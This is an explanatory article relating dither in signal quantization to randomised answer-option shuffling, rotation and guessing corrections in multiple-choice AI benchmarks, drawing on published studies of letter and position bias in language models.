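# Randomised question selection and ordering in AI benchmarks, compared with dither in signal processing

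## How dither works, and what a benchmark consists of

Dither is random noise that engineers add to a signal just before they round it. Without dither, rounding errors depend on the signal, and in a recording they are heard as distortion. Suitable dither increases the total error but turns the distortion into a steady hiss, which most listeners mind much less. Dither is now common in digital audio, and it is also used in image processing and measuring instruments.

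People who test AI systems also add randomness. They shuffle the answer options of multiple-choice questions, change the order of the questions, draw a fresh set of questions from a larger stock, or generate random inputs for a program. The tests, known as benchmarks, have fixed features that can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. Testers hope that randomness will turn this constant error into noise that averages out. This looks like dither, but how close the resemblance is depends on whether benchmarks meet the assumptions of dither theory, which are precise enough to check.

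### Rounding and its error

A quantizer is a device or rule that rounds a continuous value to the nearest of a set of fixed levels. The distance between two neighbouring levels is the step, written Δ. For a quantizer with one of its levels at zero, the output for an input w is

Q(w) = Δ · ⌊w/Δ + 1/2⌋

where the half-brackets mean "round down to a whole number". The quantization error is the difference that rounding makes, q(w) = Q(w) − w. It is never larger than Δ/2 in either direction, and it repeats with every step, so it depends only on where w lies between two levels. Plotted against w, it is a sawtooth.

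Quantization is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same error. The classical model nonetheless treats the error as independent noise, uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with a variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) of Δ²/12. *Quantization and Dither* (Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy, 1992), a survey of the theory for audio engineers, accepts this model for signals that are complicated and large compared with the step. A loud orchestral passage, for example, crosses so many levels, so irregularly, that its rounding errors can be treated as random. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) calls it a "curious fact" that the error can be uncorrelated with the input even though the input completely determines it. If the input values have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a standard deviation of one step is enough to make the error and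 the input very nearly uncorrelated.

Lipshitz and colleagues write that the classical model "fails catastrophically" for small or simple signals. They simulated a pure 1 kHz tone whose full swing covered four steps. The outline of the tone was plainly visible in the error, and the output spectrum had sharp peaks at multiples of 1 kHz that the input did not contain. A listener hears those peaks as distortion. Rounding can also produce noise modulation, in which the loudness of the background noise changes with the signal.

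### A constant input of 0.3Δ

A constant input of 0.3Δ rounds to 0 on every reading. Each reading therefore has the same error, −0.3Δ, and averaging more readings does not reduce it.

Dither adds a new random number v to the input before each rounding. Here v is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. For an input of 0.3Δ, the sum 0.3Δ + v lies between −0.2Δ and 0.8Δ. It rounds up to Δ if it exceeds 0.5Δ, which happens when v exceeds 0.2Δ and has a probability of 0.3. The output is therefore Δ with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. Its average is 0.3Δ, exactly equal to the input, even though every reading is still wrong by −0.3Δ or +0.7Δ. By the same arithmetic, any input x between 0 and Δ rounds up with probability x/Δ.

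The mean of 100 readings now typically differs from 0.3Δ by about 0.05Δ, and averaging more readings reduces the error further. Wannamaker (2003) proves in *The Theory of Dithered Quantization* that, with this dither, the average error over N readings has a mean square of at most Δ²/(4N), even if the input changes between readings. *The Application of Dither to the Quantization of Speech Signals*, a 1972 paper from Bell Labs, describes the general aim as making the error, for any given input, a random variable with mean zero instead of a fixed function of that input.

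Only some kinds of noise remove the rounding error on average. If the dither v has half the range, from −Δ/4 to Δ/4, then an input of 0.3Δ plus dither lies between 0.05Δ and 0.55Δ and rounds up only one time in ten. The average output is 0.1Δ, and averaging more samples does not remove the error of −0.2Δ.

### Schuchman's condition

Schuchman (1964), in *Dither Signals and Their Effect on Quantization Noise*, worked out which kinds of noise succeed. The answer uses the characteristic function of the dither,

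P(u) = E[e^(−2πiuv)]

where E means the average over all values of v. Roughly, P(u) measures how strongly those values cluster on a grid with spacing 1/u. Its size is 1 if they all lie on such a grid, and it is 0 if the contributions of the different values cancel. Schuchman's condition is

P(k/Δ) = 0 for k = ±1, ±2, ±3, …

The condition is that the characteristic function of the dither is zero at every nonzero multiple of 1/Δ. The quantization error of x + v is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and statistically independent of x for every input x if and only if this condition holds.

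There is a way to see this without the formula. Wrap the number line around a circle of circumference Δ, so that all the levels of the quantizer land on one point. The quantization error depends only on the position on that circle. Schuchman's condition amounts to the demand that the dither, once wrapped, cover the circle evenly. Adding the input rotates the circle, and rotating an even covering leaves it as it was. Uniform dither one step wide goes round exactly once. Dither half a step wide leaves half the circle bare, and dither one and a half steps wide covers half of it double. Gaussian noise never meets the condition exactly, but a textbook chapter, *Dither*, points out that a standard deviation of half a step comes extremely close. (P(1/Δ) is then about 0.007.)

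All of this assumes that the dither is statistically independent of the signal. If x and v are independent, the characteristic function of x + v is the product of their separate characteristic functions, so it is zero wherever the dither's is zero, whatever the input. Without independence, the product rule need not hold, so the guarantee is lost. For example, if the sender could see each v in advance and sent 0.3Δ − v instead of 0.3Δ, the quantizer would receive exactly 0.3Δ and round it to 0 every time, just as it would without dither.

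### Subtracting the dither again

In subtractive dither, the receiver has a copy of v and takes it off again after the rounding:

y = Q(x + v) − v

The output then differs from the input only by the quantization error of x + v. Under Schuchman's condition, that error is independent of the input and has a variance of Δ²/12, so the classical model, which only approximates ordinary rounding, holds exactly.

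In the example, values of v above 0.2Δ give an output of Δ − v, somewhere between 0.5Δ and 0.8Δ. All other values give −v, somewhere between −0.2Δ and 0.5Δ. Together the outputs fill the range from −0.2Δ to 0.8Δ evenly, centred on 0.3Δ. An input of 0 gives outputs that fill the range from −0.5Δ to 0.5Δ, which is the same noise around a different centre. Nobody could tell from the errors alone which input had produced them. (An input of exactly 0 did better with no dither at all, since it rounded to 0 with no error. Dither gives up such lucky cases in exchange for an error that is alike everywhere.)

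The idea goes back to Lawrence Roberts's 1961 MIT master's thesis, *PCM television bandwidth reduction using pseudo-random noise*, on sending television pictures over digital channels. The eye is very sensitive to the small jumps in brightness that rounding creates, so a good picture needed at least six bits per point. In *Picture coding using pseudo-random noise* (1962), Roberts added noise before rounding, subtracted the same noise at the receiver, and needed only three bits. Two years later, Schuchman explained why this worked.

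The receiver in Roberts's scheme did not need a recording of the noise, because synchronised pseudo-random generators at each end produced identical numbers. Such a generator computes its output from a starting number, the seed, and anyone who has the seed and the program can reproduce the whole sequence. Keeping the generators synchronised is inconvenient, however, and audio has a worse problem, because a studio that edits or processes the recording between rounding and playback has to do the same to the dither. Lipshitz and colleagues conclude that subtractive dither is generally not feasible for audio.

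### Leaving the dither in

Nonsubtractive dither leaves the dither in the signal after quantization. The output is Q(x + v), and the total error is the quantization error plus the dither itself, q(x + v) + v. Audio engineers mostly use this version. It is weaker than subtractive dither, and Wannamaker complains that engineers often confuse the two.

No choice of dither can make the total error of a nonsubtractive system independent of an arbitrary input. The output is always one of the fixed levels, which are whole multiples of Δ, and the error is the output minus the input. An input of 0.3Δ can therefore produce errors such as −0.3Δ, 0.7Δ or −1.3Δ, but never 0, whereas an input of 0 can produce an error of 0. Anyone who knows the error can work out where the input lay between two levels.

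The sum of the dither and the quantization error can still depend on the input when each is independent of it, as they are under Schuchman's condition. Wannamaker calls the opposite conclusion "flatly false", and *Dither* gives a small counterexample. Let x and y be two fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and let z be their product. Any two of the three are independent. But when x is +1, y and z are equal and their sum is +2 or −2, while when x is −1 they differ and their sum is 0. So y + z depends on x although neither y nor z does. Similarly, neither the dither nor the quantization error alone provides information about the input, but the two together do.

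What nonsubtractive dither can do is fix chosen moments of the error. (The first moment is the average error, the second the average of its square, the third the average of its cube, and so on.) Uniform dither one step wide fixes the first: the average error is zero for every input, as the example showed. It does not fix the second. At an input of 0.3Δ the error is −0.3Δ with probability 0.7 and 0.7Δ with probability 0.3, so its variance is

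0.7 × (0.3Δ)² + 0.3 × (0.7Δ)² = 0.21Δ²

At an input of 0, the sum always rounds to 0, so the variance is 0. For an input x between 0 and Δ, the variance is x(Δ − x), which peaks at Δ²/4 halfway between the two levels. The distortion is gone, but there is still noise modulation, which makes the hiss get louder and quieter as the signal moves between levels.

Triangular dither cures that. It is the sum of two independent uniform dithers, each one step wide, so it ranges from −Δ to Δ with values near zero the most common, and a graph of its probabilities is a triangle. An input of 0.3Δ now rounds to Δ with probability 0.32, to 0 with probability 0.66 and to −Δ with probability 0.02. The average output is still 0.3Δ, and the variance of the error is

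0.32 × (0.7Δ)² + 0.66 × (0.3Δ)² + 0.02 × (1.3Δ)² = 0.25Δ²

For an input of 0, the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, and the variance is again Δ²/4, as it is for every input. This is three times the Δ²/12 of subtractive dither. Lipshitz and colleagues report that no other nonsubtractive dither removes both distortion and noise modulation with so low a variance.

With two uniform dithers, the mean and variance of the error no longer depend on the input, but the third moment still does. The average cubed error is 0 at an input of 0 and about 0.05Δ³ at an input of 0.3Δ. A third uniform dither would remove this dependence but add another Δ²/12 of variance, and a fourth would do the same for the fourth moment. No finite number of dithers makes the error fully independent of the input.

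This hardly matters for audio, because listeners do not seem to notice changes in the error's moments beyond the second. Lipshitz and colleagues describe informal tests in which they and others listened to piano music, orchestral music and test tones rounded very coarsely, from 16 bits to 8. Without dither they heard obvious distortion. With uniform nonsubtractive dither the distortion disappeared, but the noise level audibly rose and fell. With triangular dither they found no case in which they could tell the error from a steady hiss unrelated to the signal. The recommendation rests on identifying which features of the error do harm and choosing noise that fixes them, so a use in which the third moment did harm would need different dither.

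Several people found these results independently. J. N. Wright derived many of them in 1979 but did not publish. Thomas Stockham found some of them again in 1980 and did not publish either, for commercial reasons, since the Soundstream digital recording system used triangular dither. *Dither* names Fleetwood Mac's album *Tusk* as one of its first applications. John Vanderkooy and Stanley Lipshitz, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, came to the subject independently in the mid-1980s and were apparently the first to publish. Their student Robert Wannamaker extended the mathematics, and *A theory of nonsubtractive dither* (2000), with Wright as a co-author, gives the full account.

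### What a benchmark consists of

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a benchmark for an AI model as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of the model's performance. Each question or task is an item, and the full set of items from which testers select a test is the pool. Many benchmarks use the whole pool every time. Where the design involves chance, a draw is one random outcome, such as a particular selection of items or order of answer options.

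The harness is the software, including its settings, that presents the items to the model and scores the answers. It sets, for example, the wording around each question and the rule for finding the answer in the model's text. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such software, argues that the harness now determines what a score means. The score is often the share of items the model got right.

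*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles on benchmarks, describes benchmarking as turning an abstract phenomenon, such as intelligence, into a concrete task, scoring models on the task, and using the scores to support a claim about the phenomenon. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores are evidence for that claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a narrower distinction, between a model's accuracy on the fixed items of one benchmark and its accuracy on all potential items of a similar kind. A model can do better on the fixed items than on the rest.

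That can happen through contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data. *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items came from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that had that site in their training data, so the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions. Its stable rankings are not evidence of accuracy, just as rounding an input of 0.3Δ to 0 a million times was not evidence that the input was 0. According to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026), NIST has since launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen.

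Even without contamination, a model can gain points from the layout of a test. An exploitable regularity is a fixed feature of a benchmark that lets a model score higher without having more of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per item, and the right answer is C in 40% of the items, including 40% of the hard ones. A model that knows half the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest will score 62.5% on average. A model that knows the same answers but chooses C whenever it is unsure will score 70%. Rerunning the test doesn't close the gap, because the answers stay in the same places.

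## The conditions under which randomising a benchmark would act like dither

Applying dither theory to benchmarks first requires counterparts for the signal, the rounding error, the dither and the listener. The signal is what the test should measure, for example the share of questions in a subject that a model can answer. The rounding error corresponds to the points that the model gains or loses through fixed features of the test. Like the error of −0.3Δ on a constant input, these points stay the same however often the test is repeated. The dither is the random draw, such as the order of the options in one run. The listener is a tester who averages over many items or runs.

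A tester who randomises a benchmark changes the test at random and leaves the model alone. Subtractive dither can be described the same way, although an engineer adds it to the signal. Its output, Q(x + v) − v, is the signal x rounded to the nearest of the quantizer's levels after all of them have shifted by −v. Adding the dither v and then subtracting it therefore has the same effect as shifting the levels at random while the signal stays fixed.

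More importantly, a shuffle is not a number on the same scale as the score, so the theorems about sums of signal and noise mostly do not apply to it. The conditions for success therefore have to come from the averages themselves.

### A score in three parts

Write the score of one model under draw r as

S(r) = T + O + E(r)

Here T is what the test should measure. The offset O is the average score over all possible draws minus T, so it is the same for every draw. E(r) is the remaining error, which changes from draw to draw and averages to zero. The equation is true by definition once T is fixed. A test without randomness has only one draw, so E is zero and O is the whole error.

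Metrology, the science of measurement, has the same division. The JCGM, the committee behind the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. The average of the random error is generally assumed to be zero.

Educational testing often uses a shorter equation that has no separate term for the offset. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, present the classical version, X = T + E, in which the true score T is the average of the observed score X over hypothetical repetitions. By that definition, a model that gains 20 points from the answer key on every run has a true score 20 points higher. If T instead means the quantity the test is intended to measure, the offset has its own term, although nobody can separate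 it from T using the scores alone.

Averaging over draws shrinks E but leaves O unchanged. Randomising therefore helps only if it moves the effect of an exploitable regularity from O to E.

### A model that always answers A

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option items and the same kind of lopsided key as before, but the favoured letter is now A. A model knows 500 of the answers and answers A on the other 500. A is correct on 200 of those, or 40%, so the model again scores 70%. If the test is meant to measure the share of answers the model knows, T is 50% and the offset is 20 points.

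Lopsided keys like this one arise easily, though they usually favour the middle letters. According to *Guess where*, a study of answer positions in multiple-choice tests, people writing a single question favour middle positions over end positions for the right answer by up to three or four to one.

The tester now shuffles the options of every item independently. On each item that the model does not know, the right answer lands on A with a probability of 1/4. The model gets 125 of the 500 right on average, for an average score of 62.5%. The number of lucky guesses has a variance of

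500 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 93.75

and so a standard deviation of 9.7 items, or 0.97 percentage points. Zimmerman and Williams (1965), in *Effect of Chance Success Due to Guessing on Error of Measurement*, give a shortcut that needs only the score. For N items with a options each, of which the test-taker gets X right, they estimate the standard deviation as √((N − X)/a). Here that is √(375/4), again 9.7 items.

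Shuffling has cut the offset from 20 points to 12.5, and E(r) now has a standard deviation of about one point. A model that always answered C, or went through the letters in turn, would do no better. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, point out that against a randomised key, any guess based on position succeeds with probability exactly one over the number of options.

### Four conditions

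Let g(r) be the number of points that a regularity adds to the score under draw r, and let ḡ be its average over all draws. Then

g(r) = ḡ + (g(r) − ḡ)

where ḡ is part of O and the bracket is part of E(r). For randomising to work like dither, four things have to be true:

1. The regularity lies in the feature that the tester randomises. Otherwise g(r) is the same for every draw, and all of it stays in O.
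2. The average ḡ is zero, or a known constant that the tester can subtract.
3. The test-taker cannot predict the draw. Otherwise it can choose its answers to suit the draw and raise ḡ.
4. There are enough draws to average, because a tester sees a few values of g(r) and never ḡ itself.

Suppose that the right option also tends to be the longest, and that a model picks the longest option whenever it is unsure. Shuffling gives the long option a new letter, but the model still picks it and gains just as much from the habit. Truong and Koyejo advise testers to randomise prompt formats and average across them, which deals with the effects of format but would not remove the effect of option length either. Adding noise in the wrong place also fails in a quantizer. If an engineer adds noise v after the rounding, an input of 0.3Δ produces 0 + v, which averages 0, so the error of −0.3Δ remains.

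The condition on the average has a precise counterpart in Schuchman's condition. Number the positions A to D from 0 to 3. Instead of shuffling fully, let the tester move all the options of an item v places along, with D going round to A. Wherever the right answer started, it is equally likely to end up in each position if and only if

E[e^(−2πijv/4)] = 0 for j = 1, 2, 3

which holds only when v takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. This is the wrapped number line again, except that the circle now has just four points. A tester who moves the options by either 0 or 1 places covers only half of it. If B, C and D are each right on 20% of the items that the model does not know, A is now right on 30% of them on average: half of its own 40%, plus half of the 20% that moves round from D. The always-A model averages 65%, and further draws of this kind will never bring that down to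 62.5%. Dither half a step wide left an error of −0.2Δ for the same reason.

Dither must be independent of the signal, because a sender who knows the dither in advance can cancel it. But a model always sees the shuffled options before it answers, so for a benchmark, the position of the right answer must be unpredictable from all the information available to the model except knowledge of the subject.

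Test makers have broken this condition by balancing answer keys instead of leaving them to chance. Bar-Hillel and Attali examined ten published SATs, the American college admission test, and found that the same letter was never right more than three times in a row, although random keys would have produced about seven longer runs. They concluded that the makers balanced the keys on purpose. Balancing makes the position of one answer depend on the positions of the others. If every letter is right equally often, someone who knows all the answers but one can work out the last by counting, and test-takers who exploit the balance in less extreme ways can also do better than chance.

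A single run can contain many draws. When the tester shuffles each item separately, one run contains 500 draws that matter to the always-A model, one for each guess. If the tester instead picks one v at random and moves the options of every item by that amount, the run contains only one draw. The model then scores 70% if v is 0 and 60% otherwise. The average is still 62.5%, but the standard deviation is 4.3 points, and the tester would have to average 20 runs, each with a new v, to reduce it to 0.97 points.

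*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a rule for how many runs are enough. The rule concerns models that answer the same question differently each time, but the arithmetic also works for shuffles. The tester runs 100 items ten times each and calculates the variance of each item's results across runs. K runs are enough if the average of these variances, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance between the items' mean scores. For the always-A model on a shuffled test, the average variance within items is 0.094 and the variance between their means is 0.141. One run is therefore too few, but ten are enough, since 0.0094 is a fifteenth of 0.141. Beyond that point, the choice of items matters far more than luck on each item.

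### Removing the gain from guessing

Shuffling makes the value of a guess known: a quarter of an item. It does not tell the tester how many guesses a model made. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an average score of

k + (1 − k)/4

A model that knows a fraction k of the answers gains (1 − k)/4 from guessing, which is 25 points if it knows nothing, 12.5 points if it knows half the answers and 2.5 points if it knows 90%. The offset that remains after shuffling therefore depends on the model. It also shrinks the differences between models, since the last two differ by 40 points in knowledge but only 30 in score.

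Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (S − 1/4)/(3/4)

The correction turns an average score of 62.5% into 50%, which is T, but it turns the original score of 70%, from before the shuffling, into 60%. It cannot replace the shuffle, because 1/4 is the right amount to subtract only if each guess has a one in four chance of being correct.

The correction for guessing is much older than AI benchmarks. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and C the number of options per question. With four options, 625 right answers and 375 wrong ones give a corrected score of 625 − 375/3 = 500. If nobody leaves a question blank, the formula only rescales the scores and cannot change a ranking.

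AI benchmarks mostly count only right answers, according to *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tried other scoring schemes on 31 models. One scheme let models abstain and deducted 1/(C − 1) points for each wrong answer. The resulting rankings were close to those by plain accuracy. Frary's point about blanks implies this result for models that seldom abstain, and the models seldom abstained on two of the three benchmarks. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction item by item because its questions differ in their number of options.

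The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists several things that weaken this assumption, including partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate options. Suppose the model can rule out one wrong option on each of the 500 items it does not know, and guesses among the other three. It gets a third of those items right and scores 66.7%, which the correction reduces to 55.6%. Whether the extra 5.6 points are an error depends on T. They are part of the offset if the test should measure how many answers the model could give without seeing any options, and part of the signal if recognising wrong answers counts as knowledge.

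False beliefs have the opposite effect. If the model picks a tempting wrong option on 100 of the 500 items and guesses blindly on the other 400, it scores 60%, which the correction lowers to 46.7%. Shuffling does not help in either case, because the model favours or rejects options based on their content.

A tester can also use the draws to remove lucky guesses instead of subtracting their average. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) considers giving credit only for items that a model gets right repeatedly. With five options, the chance that ten blind guesses are all right is about one in ten million. If the always-A model must get an item right under three independent shuffles, it gets credit for only 1/64 of the 500 items it guesses on, or about eight, and scores 50.8%. Without the shuffles, it would guess the same 200 items right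 each time and still score 70%. The method works only if luck is independent between runs, so it does not catch a model that guesses once and then chooses the same option wherever the shuffle puts it.

### Which moments randomising can fix

Uniform nonsubtractive dither makes the average error zero for every input but leaves a variance that depends on the input. Shuffling alone achieves less, because the average error it leaves, (1 − k)/4, still changes with k. Shuffling and correction together match uniform dither, as long as the model either knows or guesses blindly. The average error is then zero for every k, and the variance of the corrected score is (1 − k)/(3N) for a test of N items. For 1,000 items, the figures are:

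| Share of answers known | Average score after shuffling | Average after correction | Standard deviation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.83 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 1.29 points |
| 90% | 92.5% | 90% | 0.58 points |

For the model that knows half the answers, the correction raises the standard deviation from 0.97 points to 1.29. Zimmerman and Williams note that the correction does not remove differences in luck between guessers. They also observe that the error from guessing shrinks as knowledge grows, which contradicts the usual assumption in test theory that error and true score are uncorrelated. In audio, this dependence of the noise on the signal is called noise modulation. The higher moments also change with k, but the total of several hundred guesses is so close to bell-shaped that its mean and variance describe it almost completely.

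Audio engineers accept a louder hiss from triangular dither because it removes noise modulation, which listeners hear as noise that rises and falls. Testers have less need to remove the uneven variance in benchmark scores, because they can calculate a separate margin of error for each model from its score. It does harm mainly when someone applies a single margin to every model on a leaderboard.

Lipshitz and colleagues also assume that the quantizer never clips, meaning that the signal stays between the quantizer's lowest and highest levels. A benchmark breaks the equivalent rule if the tester reports negative corrected scores as zero. A model that knows nothing has a corrected score below zero on about half of all draws, so this reporting raises its average to about 0.7 points, a new offset that more draws will not remove. *MuseBench* avoids this by allowing scores below zero.

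## Shuffling the answer options

Some real models have behaved much like the imaginary always-A model. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked 26 small open-source models whether each of 885 statements, most of them false, was true. The options were A for yes, B for no, C for unsure and D for "prefer not to answer". Half of the models answered A almost every time, although yes was correct for only about 5% of the statements. Khatun and Brown then put the options in a new random order for each request and recorded which option the chosen letter stood for. Ten models that had nearly always given the same answer now gave all four about equally often, because they were still picking the same letter while the option it stood for varied between requests.

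Five other models kept answering mostly yes wherever it appeared. Their habit concerned the content of the option, so shuffling did not disturb it.

A model's preference for certain option letters is harder to notice in surveys, because survey questions have no right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that models' survey answers move towards uniform randomness when the options are shuffled. The original answers therefore reflected a preference for certain letters rather than opinions.

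### Letters and positions

A language model answers by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a multiple-choice question, many harnesses compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the highest. An option's letter and its place in the list can raise its probability, as can its content. For example, A is also a common English word, which Khatun and Brown suspect makes models more likely to produce it.

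In an ordinary test, a bias toward the letter A can't be distinguished from a bias toward the first option, because the first option is always A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by assigning letters and positions at random. All the models they tested showed both biases on most questions. The letter bias tended to be stronger than the position bias, especially in small models. Larger models were less sensitive to position, but the letter bias persisted at every size.

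Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, measured how many points such preferences can be worth. They used MMLU, a test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and moved every right answer to A, then every right answer to B, and so on. These are the scores, in percent, of four of their eleven models, with the mean of the four placements added:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Mean of the four |
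|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 | 44.6 |
| Llama2-13b | 52.1 | 35.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 | 44.1 | 51.4 |
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

All eleven models scored higher when the correct answer was at some letters than at others, but the letter with the highest score was not the same for every model, and it differed even between Llama2-7b and its chat version. The mean score across the four placements is never more than 2.7 points below the score in the original order, which suggests that MMLU's correct answers were already spread fairly evenly across the letters. An even spread removes most of the offset in the score but does not change the model's underlying bias towards certain letters.

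### One shuffle, several shuffles or a full rotation

A tester can shuffle the options of each item once, or repeat the test with several shuffles and average the scores. The tester can also rotate the options, so that each one appears in every position exactly once. For four options, rotation takes four runs, with the options in the orders 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. On a test of 1,000 items, the always-A model that knows 500 of the answers would score as follows:

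| Design | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle | 1 | 62.5% | 0.97 points |
| Four shuffles, averaged | 4 | 62.5% | 0.48 points |
| Ten shuffles, averaged | 10 | 62.5% | 0.31 points |
| Full rotation | 4 | 62.5% | 0 |

Under rotation, the right answer to each item stands at A in exactly one run out of four. The model therefore gets exactly a quarter of the credit for the items it does not know, and luck plays no part. (A model that guessed at random, instead of by letter, would still have good and bad luck.)

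Rotation cancels position effects without random numbers. The tester moves the options by 0, 1, 2 and 3 places, once each, instead of drawing the number of places at random. This works because an answer can be in only four positions. A quantizer's input can lie anywhere between two levels, so a short list of offsets does not cover every case. For example, adding −3Δ/8, −Δ/8, Δ/8 and 3Δ/8 in turn to an input of 0.3Δ gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and Δ. These average 0.25Δ, and repeating the list does not remove the error of −0.05Δ.

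Rotation requires running each question once per option. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a benchmark on gene knowledge, rotates the right answer through every position, which turns 2,710 questions into 9,010 runs per model. Trying every possible order would take far more runs, since five options have 120 orders but only five rotations. For long lists, even rotation takes many runs, and *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses among options without generating text, rotates short lists but uses random orders for long ones.

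Rotation puts every option in every position equally often, but it mostly keeps the same options next to each other. In the four orders above, option 2 comes directly after option 1 three times. If a weak option makes the next one look better, independent shuffles will average out that effect, but rotation will not. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) points out that the share of answers that change under rotation is a lower limit on the share that would change across all possible orders.

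Any reordering can also break questions with options such as "Both A and B", which no longer make sense once the other options move. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore checked three MMLU subjects by hand and rewrote such questions before shuffling the options.

### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

After rotating the answer options, the tester can either score each run separately and average the scores, or average the probabilities the model gave each option across runs and then pick a single answer. The two methods can give very different results.

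*BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models update their beliefs as evidence arrives, averages probabilities. It justifies this with a short proof. Suppose that each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever option stands there, so that under shift j

p_j(option) = p(option) + δ(position of the option under shift j)

where p is the probability without any position effect. Probabilities add up to 1 with and without the effect, so the δ terms add up to zero. Over a full rotation each option receives every δ exactly once, and the average is p. The proof holds only if the effect is additive. If a position multiplied the probabilities instead, or helped some options of a question more than others, the cancellation would not be exact.

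Without position bias, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each of the three wrong options 0.2. Position bias then adds 0.225 to the option at A and subtracts 0.075 from each of the others. When the right answer is at A, its probability is 0.625 and the model chooses it. When the right answer is at B, its probability is 0.325, and the model chooses the wrong option at A, which has 0.425. The same happens when the right answer is at C or D. The model is right in one run out of four, so averaging the scores gives 25% for this item, no better than a blind guess. Averaging each option's probabilities across the four runs gives 0.4 for the right answer and 0.2 for each of the others, so the model gets the item right.

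Choosing the most probable option is a kind of rounding, and it matters whether the tester averages across option orders before or after that choice. Averaging the scores afterwards shows how well the model does when it sees one order at a time. If the tester instead averages the probabilities first, the result shows how well the model could do with its predictions combined across orders, which is help it does not normally get.

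The same example shows that a letter preference can lower a model's score even when the answer key is perfectly balanced. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, found a similar effect in questions with several right answers. They shuffled the options of every question, but the 27 models they tested, including proprietary ones, still tended to avoid certain letters even when those were correct. The least biased, a Gemini model, picked right answers labelled M 6.3% less often than right answers in general.

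### Early results on MMLU

Two studies from 2024 made shuffled options well known. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on two shuffled versions of MMLU. All ten did worse on the study's chosen measure. The best, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 51.7% to 38.0%.

Their measure counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one, so the score can never exceed the model's original accuracy. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest at random, with each letter equally likely, would fall from 62.5% to 53.1% because it would have to guess right twice. The drops therefore combine sensitivity to order with bad luck in guessing, and possibly with memory of the original test. The results do show that models differ, since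 Mixtral-8x7B lost 9.5 points and the slightly weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost only 8.4.

Gupta and colleagues also noticed that more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. The losses were largest in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. Guidelines for writing tests for people recommend a logical order because a random one may make questions needlessly hard for weaker students. If the same is true of models, shuffling makes some questions harder, and averaging over shuffles cannot remove that added difficulty.

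Alzahrani and colleagues are best known for finding that small changes to MMLU can move a model by up to eight places in the rankings, but those changes include new symbols for the options and new scoring methods. They tested shuffling alone on only the three subjects they had checked by hand. Five of the eleven models changed rank, and Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth. After the shuffle, the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place were within 0.6 points of each other, so some of these places may be due to chance.

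### What shuffling leaves in place

Option order is only one of the settings in a harness. Parupudi (August 2026) compared it with two others in *There Is No Neutral Harness*. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from four families, answered the same 3,679 four-option items under 26 harness configurations. The items came from MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

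Twenty-four of the configurations combined six option orders with four prompt formats, which differed, for instance, in whether they labelled the options with letters or digits. In all 24, the model wrote an answer and the harness extracted the letter or digit. In the other two configurations, the prompt didn't list the options. The harness calculated the probability the model assigned to each option's text as a continuation of the question, and took the most probable option as the answer. The models never sampled at random, so only the harness varied.

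Parupudi picked a reference configuration, with lettered options in their original order and a written answer, then varied one setting at a time. The measure is the share of all items that a model gets right under every variant of that setting. An item that it gets right in five orders out of six counts for nothing. Averaged over the twelve models, the results were:

| Setting varied | Number of variants | Share of items right under every variant |
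|---|---|---|
| None (reference only) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Option order | 6 | 0.60 |
| Prompt format | 4 | 0.40 |
| Scoring method | 3 | 0.31 |
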